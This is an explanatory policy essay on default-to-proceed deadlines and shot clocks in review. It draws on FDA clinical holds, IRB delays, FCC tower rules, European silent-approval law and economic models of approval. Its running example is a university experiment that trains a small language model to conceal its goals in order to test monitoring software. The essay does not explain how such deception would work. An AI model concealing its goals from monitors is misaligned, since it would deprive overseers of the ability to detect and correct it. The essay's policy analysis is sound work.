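# Default-to-proceed deadlines and shot clocks in research review

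## What a default-to-proceed deadline is and why reviewers delay

A default-to-proceed deadline is a rule that lets work go ahead if its reviewer has not objected within a fixed time. It is one kind of shot clock, which is any time limit on a reviewer's decision, whatever happens if the reviewer misses it. In the United States, default-to-proceed deadlines govern the first tests of new drugs in people, changes to mobile-phone towers and, in California, building projects. The usual argument for them is that review bodies tend to become slow when they set their own pace. This argument now matters for artificial intelligence because the US government has begun to review the most capable AI models, and some future body may have to judge AI research before anyone carries it out.

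Suppose a university team wants to train a small language model to conceal its goals, to test whether monitoring software catches it. A review board must look at the plan first, and its rules give it 30 days to do so. The team submits the plan on 1 March. By 31 March the board has not replied.

Under affirmative approval, the team cannot start until the board says yes, so nothing changes when 31 March passes. The plan may still be undecided in June, however often the team complains. If the 30 days are only a performance goal, the board's yearly figures will show one more late file, and someone may have to explain it, but the team still cannot start. Under a default-to-proceed deadline, the team may start training if the board misses the date. The board can then no longer prevent the start, though it may still have the power to stop the work later.

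### The parts of a review clock

A default-to-proceed rule has to specify more than the number of days after which work can go ahead. One of the fullest examples is *Wireless Facility Modifications* (2021), from the US telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission. It gives local governments 60 days to deal with a request to add, remove or replace equipment on an existing tower, if the change does not substantially alter the tower's size.

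The 60 days run from filing, which left room for dispute over what counts as filing. Some local governments treated applications as incomplete, and did not start the clock, until the company had met city staff, consulted neighbourhood councils or spoken at public hearings. Under the FCC's ruling *Accelerating Wireless and Wireline Broadband Deployment by Removing Barriers to Infrastructure Investment* (2020), the clock now starts once the applicant has taken the first step the locality requires and has sent documents showing that the rule covers the request. If the first step is a meeting, a written request for one is enough.

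A locality can stop the 60-day clock only if the applicant agrees or the application is incomplete. If the application is incomplete, the locality has 30 days to send a written list of everything missing. The clock resumes when the applicant replies, and the locality then has 10 days to point out anything on the list that is still missing. It may not add new items to the list, since otherwise a reviewer could delay the decision indefinitely by repeatedly asking for more documents.

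The rule must also define what counts as an objection. A locality can refuse a tower request only by finding that the rule does not cover it, while drug reviewers have far wider grounds. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a drug trial may start 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives the application, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, an order that stops the trial. The company may ignore any comment that comes without such an order. The grounds for a hold in FDA's *IND Application Procedures* include an unreasonable risk to participants and too little information to judge the risk. The second ground is important in any field where hazards are poorly understood, because it lets a reviewer who cannot tell whether the work is safe object before the deadline.

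Some rules require reviewers to give reasons for an objection. The FDA may impose a hold by telephone and then has 30 days to explain it in writing. Under a stricter US rule on attaching equipment to utility poles, reproduced by CustomsMobile, an application counts as complete if the utility calls it incomplete without saying why or does not respond within 10 business days.

An agency's silence can have different legal effects. Under the drug rule, the FDA's silence lets the trial begin but does not count as approval. Under deemed approval, also called tacit approval, silence does count as approval. The tower request counts as granted once the deadline has passed and the applicant has given written notice of this. California's statute on development permits, as published by FindLaw, similarly treats a failure to act in time as approval. A default can also block the work. The Congressional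 Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018) describes a 1984 law under which certain methods of disposing of hazardous waste would become illegal if regulations for them were not ready by a set date.

Finally, some reviewers can halt work that has already begun. The FDA can suspend a running trial, so it can still stop one that went ahead because the agency didn't respond within 30 days. A reviewer without this power loses its only chance to object if it misses the deadline.

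### What happens when the reviewer is late

Legislators have attached very different consequences to a missed deadline:

- The work proceeds, as in the tower and drug rules.
- A court may order a decision. The applicant has to sue, and as the Congressional Research Service explains, a judge can tell an agency to act but cannot tell it what to decide. Some courts issue the order almost automatically once an agency has missed a statutory deadline, while others weigh the lateness against the agency's other priorities. This can take years. The law article *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines* describes a suit against the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) over regulations that were six years late, which ended with the court setting new deadlines.
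- The reviewer refunds a fee. The U.S. Code gives the EPA 90 days to review a new chemical, which it can extend by up to 90 more if it publishes its reasons. If it is late it returns the fee, unless it certifies that the company caused the delay. The company still may not manufacture, and the EPA still owes it a decision. The environmental group EDF notes that under the original law of 1976 the company could have gone ahead.
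- The agency loses something else. One US statute withheld part of the budget of certain offices until their agency had issued a rule.
- Nothing happens. Farber and O'Connell (2014), in *The Lost World of Administrative Law*, describe a White House office that had at most 120 days to approve or reject the FDA's draft food-safety rules and kept them for a year. When a judge stepped in, the order fell on the FDA, which had missed other deadlines under the same law.

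Agencies often miss deadlines that have weak consequences. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, found in *Time Limits on Agency Actions* (1978) that agencies had substantially failed to comply with every statutory time limit it studied. The R Street Institute's *Federal agencies missed half their congressional deadlines* (2015) reported that agencies had met under half of their deadlines since 1996, and named unrealistic deadlines and the lack of consequences as two of the strongest reasons. Still, according to the Congressional Research Service, agencies with a deadline finish a few months sooner on average. Automatic penalties work better, but they can have side effects. In one case study, the agency issued the rules quickly under such penalties, but it neglected other duties, passed decisions down to junior staff and arguably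 left itself too little time for some of the science.

Most of this evidence concerns the writing of regulations, which takes an agency one to two years on average and involves public comment. A board deciding on a single experiment has a smaller job. ACUS made a similar distinction when it advised Congress against time limits in general but made an exception for the clearance of private activity, where a late decision deprives both the applicant and the public of a substantial benefit. It also wanted the law to state what an applicant can do if the agency misses a limit, and accepted that a sudden rise in caseload might excuse the delay.

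### Why review bodies drift towards delay

A reviewer can err by approving work that does harm or by holding up work that would have done good. When approved work does harm, there is an identifiable victim and a record of who signed the approval and when. When good work is held up, the people it would have helped mostly never learn that they lost anything, and the researchers have reason not to complain because they will need the same reviewer's goodwill for their next project. Economists have built formal models on this asymmetry, but the clearest evidence for it comes from institutional review boards (IRBs), the committees that must approve most US research on human subjects.

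The think tank IFP argues that these boards have strong reasons to avoid federal sanctions but weak reasons to be quick. Stalled studies, missed enrolment and idle staff hurt investigators and their sponsors, and never appear in the board's budget. Most of the researchers IFP interviewed would criticise their board only anonymously, for fear of retaliation. The blogger Scott Alexander, in his Astral Codex Ten review of a book on IRBs by the physician Simon Whitney, adds that lawyers sue institutions for harming people but not for failing to help them.

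Federal enforcement strengthened these incentives. Between 1998 and 2002 the US health department suspended or restricted research at eight major hospitals and universities, and IFP reports that inspectors in those years looked largely at whether boards had documented each step properly. *Astralcodexten IRB history error* shows that the first wave followed a critical Inspector General's report in 1998. It corrects Astral Codex Ten, which traces the crackdown to the death of Ellen Roche, a volunteer in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins who died in 2001. The correct order of events, if anything, makes the incentive look worse, because it means a board's poor paperwork could get its institution's research shut down even when no patient had been injured. Boards would naturally protect themselves by documenting more.

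How much harm this caution does is far less certain. Alexander guesses, with low confidence, that IRB delays kill between 10,000 and 100,000 Americans a year, and compares this with roughly two newsworthy deaths a decade in research itself. The comparison is weaker than it looks because those two deaths happened despite review, and nobody has counted the deaths that review prevented. Whitney looked for a higher death rate before the rules tightened and found no real evidence of one. That counts against the stricter rules, but it does little to settle whether review itself is valuable.

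Not all reviewers lean towards delay. Jesse Gelsinger died in 1999 after taking part in a gene-therapy trial. By IFP's account, the lead investigator had a large financial interest in a company that stood to gain from the trial, the university depended on that company for research money, and the oversight bodies consisted largely of insiders. These ties created pressure to approve the trial. Independent boards, which charge fees and compete for clients, openly advertise their speed. A review body tends to delay when the people who can punish it care only about harm and the people who want an answer have no power over it. Many public review bodies are in this position, though a different design could change that.

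### Three causes of a late answer

People outside a review board can't easily tell why a review is late. The team with the deceptive model, for example, is still waiting in June. The board may have read the plan and found little wrong with it, but think it safer to ask another question than to approve it. The board may have only two members for 90 plans, and neither has opened this one. Or the team may have forgotten to say how it will keep the model off the internet, which the board needs to know to judge the plan.

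A default-to-proceed deadline is aimed at the first case. It makes waiting less safe for the board. If the board hasn't answered by day 30, the work can start, and the board may share the blame if it goes wrong. The board has to approve the plan, reject it with whatever reasons the rule requires, or knowingly let it through. A nervous board may well reject plans more often, so the team gets a quick answer but perhaps a worse one.

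In the second case, where the board is understaffed, the same deadline adds no reviewers. Dangerous and harmless plans alike proceed unread, unless the board protects itself by objecting to every plan it has not reached. A deadline that requires the board to decide doesn't provide staff or money either. *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines* reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission missed a three-year deadline after Congress had withheld the money for the work. An understaffed board needs more staff, or a clock that covers only the plans it can safely leave unread.

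Clock stops exist for the third case, since it would be odd to penalise a board, or expose the public, because an applicant left out a page. But a board with the first problem can pass it off as the third, as the local governments did with the tower rule. Drafters have tried to prevent this in several ways. The tower rule allows one complete list of missing items, and the pole rule treats silence about completeness as acceptance. California's statute keeps the clock running and makes inadequate information a possible ground for refusal.

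One case in the IFP report shows how several causes of delay can combine, and which delays a deadline would not prevent. A study of a rare disease, using only samples already in storage, took two and a half years to win approval. The university discouraged the investigators from writing their own application and required them to use an "IRB writer" on its staff, who took six months to produce a first draft. Contradictory edits followed, all through the same writer. When IFP later described the protocol to an independent board, the board expected to approve it in about seven days for $1,105, so the difficulty of the ethical question did not cause the delay. A 30-day clock that started on filing would not have shortened the first six months, because the application had not yet been drafted.

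### Research review and release review

A board reviewing the deceptive-model experiment has only a plan to judge, because the model does not exist yet. The experiment is meant to answer some of the questions the board would like answered before deciding. If the board wrongly approves the experiment, the laboratory's containment is still there to protect the public, and the board may be able to stop the work partway. Wrongly refusing it, or leaving it undecided for a year, loses knowledge that might be about safety.

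Review before release is a different decision, because the model already exists and the reviewer can test it. Wrongly approving the release gives the public access to the model, and if the developer publishes its weights (the numbers that make it run), nobody can recall them. If the review is slow, the main effects are that the developer loses sales and users wait for a better product, while the developer can keep using the model internally. US drug law makes the same distinction between the two stages. A trial may begin if the FDA does not respond, but a company may not sell the drug until the agency approves it.

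Most of the AI evidence so far concerns the release of models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order under which companies give the US government up to 30 days to assess frontier models, the most capable of their time, before releasing them (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The scheme was voluntary and gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). Formally, it was weaker than a default-to-proceed deadline, because the reviewer had no power to object at any point. It may have worked differently in practice. The White House finalised a testing framework in August but had not published it by September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In October, *The Many Open Questions*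 (Conner, 2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system whose coverage remained unclear.

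## What theory predicts about deadlines and default outcomes

A review can also run long because the reviewer is still learning something useful about the plan. In the main economic model of approval, a reviewer who is neither lazy nor timid may wait a long time for this reason.

### Approval as a stopping problem

Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, modelled a drug regulator that watches trial results come in and has to choose when to stop watching and approve. Each drug has a true danger μ, the rate at which it would harm people. The regulator cannot see μ. It sees the harm that has built up in the trials by time t:

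X(t) = μt + σz(t)

Here z(t) is random noise and σ sets how noisy the trials are. The regulator begins with a guess about μ, whose variance is s, and updates it by Bayes' rule as results arrive. Its remaining uncertainty is

S(t) = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²)

With the invented values s = 4 and σ² = 16, and time in months, uncertainty is 4 at the start, 2 after four months and 1 after twelve. The first four months remove twice as much uncertainty as the next eight.

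Approval brings the regulator a payoff A, after which the harm runs on at rate μ. If δ is the rate at which the regulator discounts the future, that harm costs μ/δ in total, so the drug is worth approving when μ is below δA. But the regulator does not approve as soon as its estimate of the danger drops below δA. It holds out for a lower figure:

η(t) = δA − [S(t)²/2σ²] × F″

F″ stands for how much the regulator gains from a better estimate before it commits. Everything after the minus sign is the value of waiting. That value depends on the square of the uncertainty, which in the example falls from 16 to 4 to 1, so the standard relaxes towards δA as the review goes on. The regulator approves when its estimate reaches η(t), because another month of learning is then no longer worth the delay.

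Two of Carpenter's results apply directly to slow boards. First, the chance of approval at the very start of a review is zero, however good the product. Second, although the regulator in the model cannot reject a product, it never approves some of them and keeps waiting instead. Carpenter compares this with the FDA's practice at the time of calling a drug "not approvable" and leaving the company free to send more data. For a research team, the equivalent would be a plan that stays under review permanently.

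Waiting has value in the model because the regulator cannot take an approval back. The FDA can recall a drug, but Carpenter assumes that a recall does not help the agency's reputation, since observers conclude that the approval was a mistake. The agency's political payoff from approval, A, grows with the number of patients and the number of people who lobby for each patient, and a higher A means a faster approval. Organised AIDS patients sped up the FDA's decisions in the 1980s and early 1990s. An experiment on a deceptive AI model has no such lobby, so a board's payoff from approving it is small and the wait is long.

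The delay in this model is optimal for the reviewer, but it may be too long for everyone else, depending on how far A understates what the public would gain. The argument for a deadline therefore has to be that the reviewer gives delay too little weight. If a reviewer already weighs delay and harm as the public would, and has no slack, a deadline can only make its decisions worse.

### Adding a deadline

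*Dynamic Stochastic Learning in Regulatory Optimization* (Carpenter and Grimmer, 2007) added a deadline to a model of this kind by giving the regulator a bonus for approving by a set date. It also allowed bad news to arrive either gradually, like monthly blood-pressure readings, or through rare, sudden events, like a heart attack.

The bonus lowers the standard for approval until the deadline. The regulator can keep learning until the last day without losing the bonus, so approvals peak just before the deadline, a pattern researchers have since measured in FDA drug decisions. After the deadline, the standard jumps back up. Even products that had almost qualified are now some way short of it, so approvals stop for a while.

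A larger bonus also produces more wrongful approvals, which the regulator would regret if it knew the truth. The problem is worse when harms are sudden. For example, a dangerous project that causes a visible accident once every 20 months on average would get through a one-month review without an accident 95% of the time, and through a four-month review 82% of the time. A clean record over such periods is therefore weak evidence of safety, and a reviewer who starts out slightly too optimistic has almost no chance to discover the mistake.

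Carpenter and Grimmer don't conclude that deadlines do harm on balance. Sound products reach people sooner, and this benefit may outweigh the added errors. They also leave queues out of their model and assume that the regulator studies the case the whole time, which is the assumption least favourable to a deadline.

Unlike a bonus for on-time approval, a default-to-proceed deadline gives the board no reason to approve anything, because silence has the same effect. Reasoning based on the bonus has to change for such a deadline, because the board's choice on day 30 is between silence and an objection.

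If the board can object without effort or risk and withdraw the objection whenever it likes, it will object to every plan it would rather keep waiting on. The default-to-proceed rule then works like a requirement for affirmative approval, except that the board must also send a letter objecting. If an objection takes a week of work or exposes the board to an appeal, the board will object only when more time is worth at least that burden to it. I think the theory's most useful lesson for a drafter is that the force of the deadline depends mainly on how much work or risk an objection involves, and less on the number of days.

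A default-to-proceed rule should make objections bunch before the deadline, rather than approvals as under Carpenter and Grimmer's bonus. Explicit approvals may become rare because research can proceed without them.

### Where the extra effort comes from

Reviewers usually have other work. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008), an article by the law professors Jacob Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell, centres on this problem and describes a deadline as a way for Congress to set an agency's priorities. In their account, a deadline moves a task ahead of matters the agency might otherwise have dealt with first, and if the agency has no more staff than before, other work is delayed.

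This can be what the legislature wants. Gersen and Posner (2007), in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, defend timing rules more generally as a way to reduce conflicts of interest between lawmakers and the public. But deadlines become less effective as legislatures set more of them, because an agency with many urgent tasks is again choosing its own order. Mastrodimos (2023) notes that the 1984 amendments to US hazardous-waste law set at least 44 deadlines for the Environmental Protection Agency alone, and that federal agencies have missed more than 1,400 statutory deadlines.

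SantAmbrogio (2012) distinguishes between an agency that hasn't started a task because other tasks came first and one that has started and stalled. In the first case, SantAmbrogio would have courts defer to the agency's priorities unless the challenger shows that the delay does more harm than good. In the second, courts would make the agency justify itself. A default-to-proceed deadline treats both cases the same way.

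At a research board, work without a deadline is the most likely to suffer. If new plans have a 30-day clock and inspections of running experiments have none, the board will move people from inspections to new plans. This is a problem because inspections are how the board would find out that it had let through something dangerous.

### What a month of delay is worth

An invented example illustrates the tradeoff between delay and missed harm. A board receives 100 proposals a year, of which 2 are harmful. It catches 70% of the harmful ones with a one-month review and 90% with a four-month review. Each month of delay loses 5 units of value per sound proposal, where a unit can be any common measure.

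The longer review stops 1.8 harmful proposals a year instead of 1.4, a gain of 0.4. It also delays 98 sound proposals by three more months each. At 5 units per project per month, that is a loss of 98 × 3 × 5 = 1,470 units. The longer review is therefore worthwhile only if one harmful project would do more than 1,470 / 0.4 = 3,675 units of harm, which is equivalent to delaying a single sound project for 735 months, or about 61 years. The shorter review is easily the better choice if a harmful project would merely waste money or embarrass the university.

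The break-even point moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Assumption | Extra harmful proposals stopped per year | Cost of delay (units) | Harm above which the longer review pays (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100 proposals are harmful | 0.4 | 1,470 | 3,675 |
| 2 in 1,000 proposals are harmful | 0.04 | 1,497 | 37,425 |
| 2 in 100 are harmful, and halting them later avoids 80% of the damage | 0.4 | 1,470 | 18,375 |

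The rarity of harmful proposals by itself favours a short review, because a longer one delays nearly as many sound proposals but stops only a tenth as many harmful ones. The board's power to halt work also favours a short review, because it reduces the damage from a missed hazard by 80%. Neither point supports a short review if the harm is irreversible. If a project could leak a dangerous model or pathogen, the board can shut down the laboratory but cannot retrieve what has escaped, so halting the work no longer reduces the damage by 80%.

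Rare but very large harms can change which review length is better without anyone noticing. If 2 proposals in 100 are harmful, as before, and 49 of every 50 harmful projects do 500 units of harm while the fiftieth does a million, the average is 20,490 units. That is far above the break-even point, so the four-month review is clearly better. But one of the worst proposals arrives only once in 25 years. The one-month review would miss one about every 83 years, and the four-month review about every 250. No board could learn this from its own records, which would show a series of 500-unit harms and a lot of delay that seemed pointless.

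The example relies on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that the board uses the extra three months for review. If the file would otherwise sit unread for those months, the shorter deadline does not reduce safety. The second is that a board with less time rejects no more sound proposals than a board with more time. Wrongly rejecting ten more projects worth 150 units each would lose 1,500 units, which is more than the entire gain from the shorter review.

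### Four responses to a deadline

A board that faces a default-to-proceed deadline can decide faster, review less thoroughly, object automatically or stop the clock. It will tend to do whichever burdens it least.

Legislators hope that a board will respond to a deadline by deciding faster. This is easiest when the board has spare capacity or can move staff from work that has no deadline.

If reviewers are already busy, a board may find it easier to meet a deadline by reviewing less thoroughly, particularly where nobody would trace a missed hazard back to it. In the extreme case, the board doesn't read the file and lets the project proceed by default. Nobody has to sign an approval, and when harmful projects are rare, nearly all the unread ones turn out fine.

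Reviewers are more tempted to object by reflex when they would be blamed heavily for harm and a form letter is enough to object. De Graaf and Hoogstra (2013), comparing Dutch, German and French law in *Silence is Golden?*, point out that a German authority might refuse an application simply because its time is about to run out. Carpenter's model suggests that most of these refusals would go to newcomers. Regulators in the model approve familiar applicants sooner, sometimes even ones with a worse-than-average safety record, because they have less left to learn about them, so on day 30 the board would still be unsure about the newcomers.

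A board can stop the clock most easily if it decides for itself when an application is complete, as some local governments did under the tower rule. The European rules show that this is hard to prevent. In Germany the period starts only when the application is complete, and if the authority disputes that it is, going to court takes too long to help the applicant. Dutch legislators started the period on receipt instead, reasoning that an authority with an incomplete file would otherwise have little reason to ask for the rest quickly. But the Dutch clock pauses while the applicant supplies what is missing, and de Graaf and Hoogstra found no limit on the number of pauses.

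A duty to give reasons makes objecting more work for the board. If requests for information don't require reasons, the board will send more of them, so the duty must also cover requests that stop the clock. The duty creates a more serious problem when hazards are unfamiliar. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) observe in *An FDA for AI?* that drug reviewers usually know where to look for trouble, such as the liver, and have statistical models of the risk. With the most capable AI models, nobody can yet put agreed probabilities on many of the harms. A board that must document a specific danger would then have to let through the plans it understands least. The drug rule avoids this by accepting "too little information" as a ground for a hold, but that ground also makes reflex objections easy. I don't see a way to remove this trade-off, but it would help to require the board to name the missing information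 and say how the applicant could supply it.

A board that can halt work later should be more willing to let a deadline pass and the work proceed by default. How much more willing depends on whether it would use that power. Carpenter and Ezell describe withdrawal as making a drug approval "reversible at least in fact", while Carpenter and Grimmer suggest that a regulator may avoid even investigating an old decision, because doing so would draw attention to the error. Both can be true, because withdrawal protects the public but not the regulator's reputation. A board may find it easier to halt work that went ahead through its silence, since it never vouched for that work.

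The law can also make halting expensive. After giving notice of a silent approval, a Dutch authority has six weeks to revoke it or attach conditions if this is necessary to avoid serious consequences for the public interest. If the authority acts on its own initiative, it is liable for the damage this causes the permit holder. This liability is fair to people who relied on the silence, but it gives the authority a reason to refuse before the deadline.

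### Should silence count as approval?

European lawyers have argued for years about whether an authority's silence should count as approval, mostly over business permits. The EU's 2006 Services Directive required member states to treat silence as approval for the permits it covers, unless overriding reasons of public interest, including the interests of third parties, justified a different rule.

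One argument for silent approval is that it helps applicants, who may be paying rent on an empty shop while they wait for a decision. The European Commission wanted to remove the delays, costs and discouragement that slow procedures cause, and silent approval gives applicants a remedy without a lawsuit. It also forces a legislature to acknowledge that a default is a choice. *Statutory Hammers* (2026) makes this point about statutes that impose a fallback rule if an agency fails to regulate, arguing that without the fallback, inaction can seem neutral when it actually favours one side. This argument shows that somebody should choose the default deliberately, but that default could just as well be refusal.

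De Graaf and Hoogstra object that a legislature creates a permit to protect some public interest, and silent approval grants the permit without anyone having considered that interest. Neighbours and other third parties get no hearing beforehand. A court that later reviews the approval has no written reasons to examine. A silent approval also lacks conditions fitted to the case, although Dutch law partly makes up for this by attaching the standard conditions automatically.

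Silent approval can also serve the applicant poorly. In France, if the authority gives no proper notice of a silent approval, the approval can in principle be challenged in court at any time. In Germany, third parties can appeal once they learn of the approval, so a careful permit holder will probably wait for the appeal period to end before starting work. A research team's lawyers might advise the same, and the university's insurers might insist on it, in which case the team would not start work when the deadline passed.

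De Graaf and Hoogstra also find the directive close to circular. A state may require a permit only if an overriding public interest justifies it, and the same kind of interest justifies an exception from silent approval. So any justified permit requirement would seem to qualify for the exception. By the same reasoning, if officials can safely let an application through unread, nobody should have had to apply. I find this argument persuasive for permits where a single mistake is grave, but weaker for routine ones, where checking most applications may be worthwhile even though an occasional unread one does little damage.

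The main alternative is to treat silence as refusal. From 1864 French law treated a minister's failure to answer as a refusal, so that the applicant had a decision to challenge in court. The refusal rule protects the public while the case is pending, but leaves the applicant to pay for litigation. In 2013 France made silent approval the general rule, but with so many exceptions that de Graaf and Hoogstra called the change "largely cosmetic or symbolic". Spain had made a similar change in the 1990s, and silence there still meant refusal more often than approval. According to Dragos, Kovač and Tolsma, in *The Sound of Silence in European Administrative Law*, no legal system relies on only one of these rules.

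I think silent approval makes most sense where harm is small or reversible and the reviewer looks at every file early on. Silence is then somewhat informative, because the reviewer has probably looked and seen nothing alarming, whereas silence from a board that is months behind is uninformative.

### Predictions to test

If this reasoning is correct, operating records should show several things:

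- Decisions bunch shortly before a deadline. They are mostly approvals where the reviewer gets credit for approving on time, and mostly objections where silence lets the work proceed.
- Products approved just before a deadline cause more trouble later than those approved well before or after it, especially where harms are rare and sudden. If they do no worse, the deadline was probably removing idle time.
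- A switch to default-to-proceed raises the rate of objections where objecting is cheap. If reviewers soon lift most of the new objections without any change to the plan, they were buying time.
- Requests for missing information increase near the deadline, and increase less where the reviewer may send only one list.
- Work without a deadline slows down when other work acquires one.
- New applicants receive more of the last-minute objections than familiar ones.
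- Applicants often hold back after the deadline has passed if someone could still revoke or challenge the silent approval.

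## Records from clinical trials: the FDA's 30-day clock and ethics committees

A drug trial in the United States usually needs clearance from both the FDA and an IRB. Under the FDA's default-to-proceed deadline, the trial can go ahead if the agency doesn't object within 30 days. The IRB has to actively approve the trial, with no federal time limit. Because officials at both bodies have more to fear from a death than from a slow answer, comparing the two is one of the few ways to see how a default-to-proceed deadline works over many years and thousands of cases, although they differ in more than the deadline.

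### From filing to day 30

The company or university responsible for a trial, called the sponsor, files an investigational new drug application (IND) describing how the drug is made, how it affected animals and how the trial will run. The FDA tells the sponsor in writing when it received the application, and the 30 days run from that date. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the agency can let the trial start sooner, but nobody may give the drug to a person until the IND is in effect. The same rule requires the sponsor to follow the regulations on consent and ethics committees (institutional review boards, or IRBs), so the trial still needs the committee's approval even if the FDA raises no objection.

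The 30-day deadline leaves FDA reviewers little spare time. The agency's biologics centre, which handles vaccines and cell and gene therapies, has followed the procedure in *SOPP 8201* (2026) since January. Reviewers who see a possible reason for a clinical hold aim to ask the sponsor about it by day 21, if staffing allows. Their recommendation must reach the division director at least two business days before day 30, and the centre must tell the sponsor of a hold by day 30. If day 30 is a Sunday, the centre calls the sponsor on the Friday before.

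The FDA must also try to work with the sponsor to settle a problem before it imposes a hold, unless patients are in immediate and serious danger. Under the centre's procedure, staff can impose a hold without a discussion if they try to reach the sponsor and fail.

Besides unreasonable risk and missing information, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) lists several grounds for stopping a phase 1 trial, usually the first and smallest, including unqualified investigators and a misleading brochure informing them about the drug. From phase 2 onwards, the FDA can also stop a trial whose design clearly cannot meet its stated aims, but it cannot stop a safe phase 1 trial merely because it expects to learn little from it. One of the FDA's examples of a valid reason to stop a trial is a plan to dose every volunteer at once with a product that might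 cause a sudden, unpredictable reaction.

Researchers who want to test a treatment on emergency patients who cannot consent need the FDA's written authorisation first. They cannot start just because 30 days have passed without a reply.

Sponsors could at first begin testing as soon as they filed an IND. The FDA appears to have added the 30-day wait by regulation in 1970. The wait was therefore a new restriction on researchers, though it can look like a concession when compared with affirmative approval. In 1987 the agency set out its procedures for clinical holds despite objections to both the criteria and the process, which it answered in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*. Congress put the main rules into statute in November 1997, through section 117 of the FDA Modernization Act.

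### After a hold, silence keeps the trial stopped

That act also gave the FDA 30 days to answer a sponsor who asks it to lift a hold, but this deadline works differently from the first.

Suppose the FDA receives an IND on 1 March. If the sponsor has heard nothing by 31 March, it can start the trial. If the agency instead phones on 31 March to impose a hold, it has until 30 April to explain the hold in writing. Suppose the sponsor then repeats an animal study and sends a full answer on 1 June. The FDA must reply by 1 July. If it doesn't, it has missed a statutory deadline, but the trial stays on hold. FDA's *Investigational New Drug Applications; Clinical Holds* (1998) states that the sponsor must wait until the agency tells it that the hold is over.

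So the FDA's first decision has a default-to-proceed deadline, but a trial on hold needs the agency's affirmative approval to proceed, and a shot clock applies to each of those later decisions. Until 1999 the regulation allowed for holds that ended once the sponsor had made the correction, without further word from the agency. The FDA removed that provision, explaining that problems simple enough to fix this way could be settled in discussion and did not call for a hold.

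The agency also has considerable control over the second clock. The 30 days start only when it receives a "complete response", one that addresses every issue in the hold letter, and the agency decides whether a response is complete. At the biologics centre, reviewers tell a sponsor within 30 days if its response is incomplete, and the hold continues. The centre can also continue a hold because it has found new deficiencies in the response. Reviewers of mobile-phone towers may not add new items to their first list of what is missing, but such additions are harder to forbid in drug review, where a new animal study can reveal a new danger.

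A sponsor can ask the FDA to reconsider a hold. If every trial under an IND stays on hold for a year, the agency may classify the application as inactive. The FDA's performance goal for replying to sponsors is looser than the statute. Two members of Congress noted in a letter published by Rep. Brett Guthrie's office (2023) that the agency had agreed with industry to answer complete responses to holds within 30 days in 90% of cases.

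A reviewer with doubts on day 29 therefore has a strong reason to object. Objecting requires a director's decision, a phone call and a letter, and from then on the sponsor bears the burden of delay. If this incentive alone determined the outcome, the FDA would put most new applications on hold.

### How often the FDA objects

In fact it holds fewer than one in ten. In the year to September 2013, the FDA's drug centre received 1,410 new INDs and put 125 of them on hold within the first 30 days. Rates in particular fields vary a great deal:

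| New INDs | Period | Number | Put on hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types, drug centre | Year to September 2013 | 1,410 | 125 (8.9%) |
| Cancer drugs | 2014–2017 | 956 | 75 (7.8%), a third of them after the first trial had begun |
| Cell and gene therapies | 2021–2023 | 585 | 126 (21.5%) |
| Plant-based drugs | All years to 2020 | 739 | About 25%, including withdrawals |

The cancer figures come from a 2020 FDA analysis that the blog Awesome Capital (2024) reposted in a news story. Marden and Cho (2024), in *Cell & Gene Therapies*, took the third row from a May 2023 FDA letter to Congress. The last row is from *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management*.

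Most holds in the 2013 group concerned gaps in the application. Of the 125 holds, 67 involved clinical problems, 60 involved product quality and 39 involved animal toxicology, and many applications had more than one kind of problem. Of the 60 with quality problems, 22 lacked proper certificates of analysis, the laboratory results that show what is in a batch, and seven lacked most or all of the section on manufacturing. Of the 67 with clinical problems, 62 had inadequate safeguards in the trial plan, such as rules for when to stop dosing. The sponsor had ignored a known danger of the drug or its class in only five.

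This pattern makes sense because the FDA cannot stop the 30-day clock while it waits for a missing document, so it uses a hold where other systems would stop the clock. Many of these 125 decisions meant, in effect, that the file was not ready. Some of the missing documents mattered, though. Without a certificate of analysis, for example, nobody outside the manufacturer can tell whether a vial contains what its label claims.

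The FDA lifted 64 of the 125 holds within a year, after a median of 111 days and a minimum of 32. That median excludes the 61 applications it did not release. If they are included, the median becomes the second-longest of the 64 release times. The longest was 341 days, so a typical hold probably lasted much longer than 111 days. These times also include the sponsor's own work on the problem, which may take months if an animal study has to be repeated.

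Of all 1,410 applications, about 91% cleared FDA review within 30 days and about 96% within a year. For the roughly 9% that did not clear within 30 days, review could take most of a year or end the project.

The high rate for cell and gene therapies fits Carpenter's model, which predicts that unfamiliar applicants will meet more objections. Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023) reports that Peter Marks, then head of the biologics centre, also pointed to inexperienced sponsors and applications that lacked key information. The 2013 figures fit the model less well. Companies received 60 holds and academic researchers 65 on roughly equal numbers of INDs, although one would expect the academics to be less familiar to the agency and less practised at filing.

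A later FDA project found a larger gap. *An Analysis of Pharmaceutical Quality Deficiencies Responsible for Clinical Holds*, by Chatterjee, Yang and colleagues, identified 147 commercial and 211 research INDs on hold between June 2016 and June 2021. The "over 1000" applications examined can't be all those from the five years, because the drug centre receives about 1,500 new INDs a year. Dividing the number of holds by that total therefore wouldn't give the overall hold rate.

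### Do reviewers use holds to buy time?

Some people in the industry believe that the FDA uses clinical holds to gain more time for review. Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA associate commissioner, told Pink Sheet that the agency's questions "always hit at the end of the ninth inning." He said they may begin on day 29, and that some trials never come off hold after several rounds. In a 2023 letter, Reps. Brett Guthrie and Anna Eshoo told the FDA's biologics centre not to use holds for this purpose. They had heard from researchers and patients that it was holding trials over issues that a conversation might have resolved.

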